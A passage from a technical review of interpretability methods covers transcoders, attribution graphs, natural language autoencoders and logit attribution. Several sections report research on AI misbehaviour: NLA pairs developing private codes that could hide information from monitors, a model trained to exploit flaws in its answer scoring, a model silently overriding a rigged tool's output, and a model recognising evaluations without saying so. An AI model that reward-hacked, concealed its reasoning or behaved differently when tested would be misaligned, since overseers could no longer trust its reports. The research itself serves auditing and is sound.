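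Lange and colleagues found some support for the general circuit. The verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This shows that the model responds to the latents' directions, but not that it normally uses them to complete the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

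Shabalin and Piotrowski add some indirect evidence. In two public CLTs, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it tended to match the MLP's neurons (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the model and layer). They call this result preliminary.

The most direct remedy would be to add up the decoder lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to a second layer is penalized more. Lange and colleagues proposed this without having tried it. A commenter who had used such a penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active latents were distributed across layers.

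### Would unusual inputs expose the shortcut?

Another commenter suggested testing the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1. If the CLT's outputs then differed from the network's, the example would be more convincing, because in the commenter's view faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the test but thought matching outputs was not enough for faithfulness. For example, two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but their circuits would differ. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

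A hand-built shortcut shows that both have a point. Replace the second layer's neuron with four that read the original inputs directly, one for each choice of signs, and add up their outputs:

i = Σ ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

The shortcut matches the two-step circuit on all 16 training inputs and whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, so testing values such as 0.3 would not distinguish them. Outside that range the circuits can differ. With a = 1.25, b = −1.25 and c = d = 1, the two-step circuit gives 0.5 and the shortcut gives 0.

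Inside the range, even the slopes with respect to the four inputs are the same for both circuits. But if someone sets e, f, g and h to zero, the two-step circuit always outputs 0, while the shortcut's output doesn't change. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of such an edit needs the right circuit, even if no unusual input ever occurs. Matching the Jacobian of each layer separately would also detect the shortcut, because the real second layer responds to e, f, g and h.

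### Several circuits inside one network

The same ambiguity arises without transcoders when researchers explain a network by a subcircuit, which keeps some of the network's neurons and connections and removes the rest. In a very small network, they can check every subcircuit. For a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, this search found several subcircuits that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the smallest did not single one out.

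Adding noise to the inputs or making them much larger didn't single out one subcircuit either. When the network had been trained on noisy inputs, the two leading subcircuits remained hard to tell apart. When it had been trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another on large ones. The subcircuits' raw outputs differed, but rounding them to 0 or 1 hid the differences.

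Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose a network averages two calculations, |a − b| and a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), which both equal XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. If it answers "true" whenever the average exceeds 0.25, either calculation gives all the right answers by itself. Ablating them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the network uses both.

### Testing attribution graphs

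Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without starting from an error node. They give these examples, with path lengths for a prompt about capital cities and scores for a sentence from a patent document:

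| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. If 80% of the input at each step is explained, 0.8ⁿ of the influence survives n steps. This gives 0.60 for 2.3 steps at 80% and 0.40 for 3.7 steps at 78%. Both are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Shorter paths can therefore raise a CLT's replacement score, whether or not the model's own computation takes few steps.

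The shorter paths in CLT graphs are partly intended. Models often repeat the same information in successive layers to keep it strong, and a CLT can represent it once. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, and this was missing from the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model does use this reinforcement, the CLT is unfaithful here.

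Neither score tests mechanism, so they also ablated every latent in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded how much each later latent changed. The graph's predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement is built in, because direct edges are almost certain to be confirmed when attention is frozen. The informative cases are the indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third.

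A broader test compared how the original model and the substitute responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs, which reconstructed the MLP outputs better, did slightly worse on the direction of the response and clearly worse on its size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a smaller error after one layer, but the errors then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

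In individual case studies, the researchers usually change several related latents at once and choose the range of layers where this has the largest effect. These tests can support a broad account of the mechanism without confirming each edge in the graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

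## Describing activations in words: variance explained and the truth of the description

The latents in an attribution graph need labels, usually written by a language model, before a person can read the graph. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation directly in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training two language models to work as a pair.

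The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and computes an activation ĥ(z). Training minimises the difference:

loss = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The fit score is variance explained, as for an SAE. The derived quantity is whether the statements in the text are true, which the loss doesn't measure. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the text can still describe it wrongly.

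### Two stages of training

Both models start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The verbalizer's prompt contains the activation in place of a word. The verbalizer hasn't been trained on such prompts before, so at first it writes nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage cut off at a random point and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activation from the summary. After the warm-up, the pair typically explains 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

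The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new texts, and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm-up version. Variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

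The team rescales every activation to length 1 first, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the score as they did in GPT-2. But this means the score ignores anything the model stores in an activation's length.

### Information in the texts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts become more informative using five evaluations with known answers. In one, a grader classifies the source passage after reading only the NLA's text. Scores improved with variance explained for all three models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small; the Opus NLA's classification accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. This NLA had the lowest variance explained throughout but scored best on four of the five evaluations. However, the three models differ too much for a fair comparison. A language model that read the source passage would also do well on these tests, so they don't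 show that getting the answers requires an NLA.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) made the test harder. They trained NLAs by the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and paired similar passages that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" when the question is who lent the book. A judge model answered the question once with the right passage's description and once with the other's. After the warm-up, the right description made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong one did. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the ratio was between about 3 and 11.

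So the texts do gain details specific to their passage. However, most of the rise came from the wrong description misleading the judge more. The benefit of having the right description rather than none grew much less.

### How many statements are false

The same texts contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages, then had Haiku 4.5 split each resulting text into claims and check them against the passage. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. One passage was about Korean historical records, but the NLA's text wrongly described it as mentioning a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok".

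They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this pattern seems to favor true claims. The pattern was also too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

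Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these errors cast doubt on NLA descriptions of a model's thinking, which nobody can check against the passage. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since those were more often true.

Lek and colleagues evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. With only the NLA's text to go on, a judge picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Yet the passage failed to support, or contradicted, 76–93% of the claims in the texts. (This count leaves out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.)

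In their own training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Better reconstruction didn't prevent unsupported claims, but these correlations don't show that it caused them, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The rate was flat in Anthropic's study, and the difference may come from the models or the judges.

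### How a false text can score well

The loss can't favour true wording over a consistent set of false labels. Suppose the verbalizer writes "market" whenever a story is set in a forest, and "forest" whenever it is set in a market. A reconstructor trained on these texts learns to swap the words back, and the loss is the same as with the right words. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling π of the texts, because a reconstructor that first undoes π produces the same activations as before:

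ĥ(π⁻¹(π(z))) = ĥ(z)

Only the warm-up and the penalty for drifting from it give the pair a reason to use words in their ordinary sense.

Such shared habits have appeared in artificial data. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small language models on stories built from a template, so all the true details were known. For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the NLA wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror. The reconstruction from this description was nearly perfect, and it got worse when "market" or "mirror" was changed to another false word. Codes like this developed in all five ordinary training runs. Some used details from a part of the story that the model hadn't read yet.

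The coded words had little effect on a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the pair's texts, but the true words still affected its output. This suggests that the code was specific to the pair. Nobody has shown that the released NLAs use such codes.

Researchers have observed that the released NLAs fail by giving a true theme with invented details. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. But when a topic was known to be present, the test detected it in only 28% of cases. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 8%.

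Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured what this means for someone who has to choose between descriptions. He had a released NLA's reconstructor turn rival descriptions into activations and picked the one closest to the real activation. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim changed to something false, it won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than guessing. (The "right" descriptions were the NLA's own texts, which may have contained errors already.)

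False details can still help the reconstruction because an invented name often fits the theme, as when the wrong Korean king still indicates Korean history. In an informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of the specific claims were unsupported, but replacing all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered variance explained by 0.22, compared with only 0.07 for rewriting the topics and style. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so other hints in the text could make up for the loss. Replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe" also changes the apparent topic, so the result doesn't prove that the pair had a private code.

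Wording could also carry information beyond its plain meaning, through the order of points or the choice between synonyms. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm-up, some texts became garbled while variance explained kept rising. They found little sign of hidden information in the finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the fit only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. They think hidden information would probably appear with enough further training.

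Other tests agree. Denamganaï found that a neutral rewrite cost only 2.1% of the distance to a description of another activation. Dingeto measured how much of the reconstruction score survived different changes to the text:

| Change to the text | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

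These results rule out a code that depends mainly on exact phrasing, but not one like Dingeto's, in which "market" stands for "forest", because a paraphrase would still place the story in a market.

### Starting from false summaries

If the loss doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, the warm-up should matter a great deal. A robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm-up and keeping the rest of the training the same.

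In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every text, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of texts after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The length limit probably explains both results, because words that don't help the reconstruction leave less room for words that do.

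In the third version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the passage but false. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim in the NLA's texts for accuracy, with partial credit, on 1,000 new passages:

| Warm-up summaries | Variance explained, after warm-up | Variance explained, end | Claim accuracy, after warm-up | Claim accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
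| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs' final variance explained differed by only 0.02, but claims from the ordinary NLA were about ten times as accurate. Anyone choosing between them by fit would have to rely on that small gap. Reinforcement learning raised the ordinary NLA's fit while its accuracy fell by almost two thirds, to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues found a similar figure for Anthropic's own Qwen NLA, where the passage supported about 7% of claims.

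The false summaries still contained some correct information. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and this may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, explained 0.67 of the variance. The study used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents. The claims may be much more accurate on a larger model. They were for Opus 4.6, though its NLA explained less of the variance (0.61).

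### Changing the reward

A direct remedy is to reward true statements as well as fit. A preliminary experiment, described in a forum post, added to the reward the share of names and numbers in the description that also occur in the source passage. Over 800 further steps on Qwen 3.6-27B, accuracy by this measure rose from 0.124 to 0.417 with no visible loss of fit (variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419).

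Without a second run that continued for 800 steps on the old reward, we can't tell how much the change reduced the improvement in fit. The new term also counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer could raise its score by naming fewer things or using only common names.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because the usual loss also fails to reward some true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A text stating that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But for activations and reconstructions of length 1, the best achievable loss is

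2 − 2‖average of the activations that fit the text‖

The two horizontal activations average to zero, and so do all four. The loss is 2 either way, and the true statement earns nothing.

Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal settles it. The judge's choice of continuation stayed about as accurate as before, and fewer claims were unsupported:

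| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct continuation, standard NLA | Correct continuation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Most claims remain unsupported, and Lek and colleagues note that their reward doesn't require support from the passage either.

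### Findings confirmed by other means

The best evidence for NLAs comes from conclusions that researchers checked in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned the language long before the model used it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

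In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem.

Editing the text provides a causal test. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model, but not that the rest of the text was true.

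NLAs also helped in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that researchers trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor without access to the training data found this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned as well as on the activations.

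Claims about what a model represents but doesn't output are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript and looked in the NLA's texts for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model's output never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

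No one can observe the model's belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it. Steering the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered the NLA's measure on all six evaluations they tried. Making the prompts more realistic didn't raise it on any of eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. They use the measure only to compare conditions, because it isn't calibrated. In a blackmail scenario, it was even lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested.

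## When good fit is enough

A researcher doesn't always have to check a derived quantity separately. Sometimes good fit guarantees that the quantity is accurate. In other cases, the part the decomposition leaves out is visible, or a later test would catch a mistake.

### Linear readouts that follow the variance

By the bound derived at the start, the relative squared error of a linear readout is at most the variance unexplained times the amplification factor. If a decomposition leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, the worst cases are:

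| Amplification factor | Share of variance along the readout | Worst-case squared error | Worst-case typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2% | 250% | 1.58 |

With a factor of 1, the fit score alone is enough. With a factor of 5, the readout is rough but still informative. With a factor of 50, the bound guarantees nothing, and a decomposition would have to explain 99.9% of the variance to bring the worst-case error back to 5%.

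Few readouts have a small factor. A direction with a factor of 5 or less accounts for at least a fifth of the variance, so at most five orthogonal directions can have a factor this small, however many dimensions the activations have.

The guarantee extends to a group of directions taken together, whose factor is one divided by the group's share of the variance. In the vision model DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96.2% of the variance, which leaves a factor of 26 for everything else. Their SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the variance outside PC1. Registers, which are extra tokens that can hold the model's extreme values, cut PC1's share to about 4% and almost closed this gap. (The two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 is also less dominant, were the ones with stable feature rankings.)

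A small average error can hide large errors on rare inputs. An average squared error of 5% could come from errors of about seven standard deviations on one input in 1,000 and no error on the rest. The bound also covers only readouts from the full reconstruction, so it doesn't apply to a single latent.

### Exact decompositions

Some decompositions leave nothing over. Just before a transformer produces its logits, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding e, the outputs aᵢ of the attention heads and the outputs mₗ of the MLPs. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to split the margin between two possible answers, y and y′:

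logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

Here w is the direction that separates the two answers, and ρ is the root-mean-square size of the whole sum. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The terms add up exactly to the margin, so there is no reconstruction error.

But an exact sum can still support very different conclusions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split logits among single neurons and attention channels in 18 models to measure how many of these components a prediction depends on. Many contributions cancel, and the total against the predicted token was typically seven times the net amount in its favour.

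Suppose 800 components each add 0.01 to a logit and 700 each subtract 0.01, for a net contribution of 1. It takes 1,350 components to reach 90% of the total absolute contribution, but any 90 of the 800 positive components are enough to reach 90% of the net. In Oskin's models, counting by absolute contribution gave between 3,000 and 200,000 components per prediction, while counting by net contribution gave dozens.

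Oskin argues for the smaller count and supports it with an ablation test. In a model built like GPT-2, keeping eight chosen components and setting all the others at that position to zero was enough to produce the same token. Eight random components did not produce it on any of the 115 predictions he tested. Both counts use the same exact sum, so the evidence for the smaller one comes from this test.

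Attribution can also credit a component for output that later components erase. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six heads in the third layer of a four-layer model erased most of the output of one head in the first layer. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the logits.

One of Janiak and colleagues' prompts ends "either on the top or on the", and the model continues with "bottom". According to attribution, the first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose the word. They recommend combining attribution with such interventions.

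### Residuals kept as a separate term

If a decomposition isn't exact, a researcher can carry the residual through the calculation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ and vᵢ are a latent's activation and direction, b is a constant and ε is the SAE's error. They then treat ε as one more part of the network and measure its effect in the same way as a latent's. For example, they take the value of one part from a run on "The teachers", put it into a run on "The teacher", and estimate how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are".

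The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. A circuit of fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Performance fell severely when they removed the error terms in the residual stream, and less when they removed those in the attention and MLP outputs. A circuit diagram without error terms would not have shown how much the model's performance depended on what the SAEs left unexplained.

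The residual can also turn out to be unimportant. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides a model's preference for one token over another among SAE latents. In one example, the exact margin between the two tokens is 4.31 logits and the residual contributes 0.09, so the residual can't account for the preference, whatever it contains.

An error term measures how much of an effect the latents miss, but it doesn't identify what they miss. In attribution graphs, likewise, a path traced back to an error node stops there. A small error term also doesn't show that the latents divide up the rest correctly. For example, the cancelling pair that rebuilds (1, 0) has no residual.

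### When the score measures the intended use

Suppose a researcher wants a simplified model only to predict the original model's answers on a certain kind of text. The share of matching answers is then both the fit score and the derived quantity. A high score on fresh samples of that text is enough, even if the simplified model works differently inside.

This no longer holds when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to choose the right closing bracket. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the directions along which those vectors vary most.

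With just four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who used the simplified model to predict how the original would generalise would have been too pessimistic.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

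Models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst gap came from simplifying a single attention head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

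One likely cause is that a feature can vary little in the training data but matter on harder inputs. A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), gives a simple demonstration with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only the top two principal components of its activations, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

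### When only one set of parts is possible

Good fit would also be enough if only the true parts could produce it. Dictionary-learning theory gives conditions for this. One uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, if

spark > 2m

then no activation can be an exact sum of at most m directions in two different ways. If it could, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, and the condition forbids this.

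The directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but the three together are not. The condition therefore holds for one active latent and fails for two, which is why the signal (1, 0) had both a one-latent and a two-latent solution.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers use stricter conditions that are easier to check. A standard one guarantees that the solution is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.031 or more, so this condition can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 16 active latents. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had these dimensions and used 64 active latents, so the condition can't show that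 their solutions are unique, although they could be.

These conditions assume the dictionary is already known. Learning it from data also requires varied examples. If "red" and "triangle" always occurred together with the same relative strength, no method could separate them. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. If the number of features isn't known in advance, the theorem still applies and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data.

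For SAEs, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when the dictionary is wide enough and features are so rare that almost every input contains only one. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this requirement, so it conflicts with heavy superposition. GPT-2's 768 dimensions, for example, would allow at most 1,536 features.

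*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is "poorly understood" whether real SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for uniqueness. It also notes that the usual one-step encoder may be too simple to find the solutions the theory describes. Even if the right solution is unique, training still has to reach it. On synthetic data with known features, three of the four SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9% of the features.

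### Latents that only suggest hypotheses

A wrong latent does less harm if a researcher uses it only as a source of ideas. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between using SAEs to act on known concepts and using them to discover unknown ones. They describe a study that looked for what makes people click on news headlines:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
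2. Select the latents whose activations best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, for example as "protests or actions of dissent".
4. Label the headlines directly for that concept and test whether it predicts clicks.

The last step doesn't use the SAE, so even if the latent fired on only half of the headlines about protests, or its description was wrong, the direct labels would still give the right answer about protests. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

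Detection and steering lack this safeguard because they use the latent directly. Peng and colleagues cite a study of 113 detection tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider detection and steering the more important uses.

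The final test must use new data, because if a researcher checks 10,000 unrelated latents at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will appear to predict clicks by chance. Testing also can't recover a pattern that the SAE missed, such as the country-name pattern missing from one of Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs. A successful test shows that headlines about protests attract readers' clicks, but not that the language model has a feature for protests.

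### What very poor fit rules out

The fraction of variance unexplained is a weighted average of the fractions unexplained in each principal component, so a decomposition that leaves 60% unexplained must miss at least 60% of the variance in at least one component. Such a reconstruction can't be a general substitute for the activations, and its latents can't be a complete list of what the activations contain.

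A particular latent can be right even when the fit is poor. In the two-number example, a decomposition that kept only b would explain 1% of the variance and still recover b perfectly. In *Learned feature representations*, two principal components were enough for the easy feature, regardless of how much variance they left out.

A researcher can check whether a poor fit matters by comparing the readout from the original activation with the readout from the reconstruction. For an edit or a causal claim, they would also need to test the effect on the model, since its later layers may depend on the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

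### A precedent from movement science

Researchers who study movement have had a similar debate. A muscle synergy is a group of muscles that activate together in fixed proportions. A few synergies can often account for most of the activity recorded from many muscles, and some researchers take this as evidence that the nervous system controls movement through synergies.

de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2013), in *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, tested what happens to the resulting force. Six men pushed with a fixed wrist towards 16 targets on a screen while electrodes recorded five muscles. The researchers had estimated how strongly and in which direction each muscle pulled, so they could replace the recorded activity with its reconstruction from synergies and calculate where the cursor would have gone. They did the same for simulated activity in 13 muscles that act on the elbow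 and forearm.

| Muscles | Synergies | Activity explained | Average miss, as share of target distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, recorded | 1 | about 50% | no movement towards any target |
| Wrist, recorded | 4 | 95% | 13.5% |
| Elbow, simulated | 4 | 94% | 14.6% |
| Elbow, simulated | 5 | 98.5% | 7.5% |

With the original wrist activity, the average miss was 3.6%. The synergies mostly made the force too weak, because they activated opposing muscles together, but it still pointed roughly the right way. (The score in the table also gives credit for reproducing the muscles' average activity. Measured as variance explained, the four wrist synergies scored 91%.)

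For example, suppose two opposing muscles have activities c + d and c − d, where c and d are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. A synergy that activates both muscles equally can reproduce c, which explains 90% of the total variance. But the net force is the difference between the two activities, 2d, and the synergy produces none of it. The amplification factor for the net force is 10, so leaving 10% of the variance unexplained is enough to lose the force completely.

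Better fit didn't always mean more accurate aim either. When de Rugy and colleagues used only eight of the 13 elbow muscles, a set with overlapping functions needed fewer synergies to explain 90% of the activity than a more varied set. But even with all eight synergies, the overlapping set missed by more than 30% of the target distance on average, while the varied set's average miss fell to 3.8%.

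However, the size of the problem depends on the task. *Effective force control by muscle synergies* (Berger and d'Avella, 2014) recorded 13 arm muscles and found that four or five synergies could produce forces in several directions as accurately as the individual muscles.

The problem with weighting by variance applies directly to neural networks, because the force was a linear readout of muscle activity. A second result from de Rugy and colleagues also applies. They simulated muscle activity that reached the targets with as little effort as possible, with no synergies built in, and a few synergies fitted it about as well as they fitted the real recordings. Good fit was therefore weak evidence that the nervous system uses synergies, just as good SAE reconstruction is weak evidence that a model uses the SAE's latents.

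The size of the errors in the muscle study can't be used to predict their size in interpretability, because there were fewer synergies than muscles, while SAEs usually have more latents than the activation has entries, and a network's later layers are not a simple linear readout. Networks are also much easier to test. De Rugy and colleagues had to estimate each muscle's pull from imperfect recordings, but an interpretability researcher can replace an activation with its reconstruction and measure exactly how the model's output changes.
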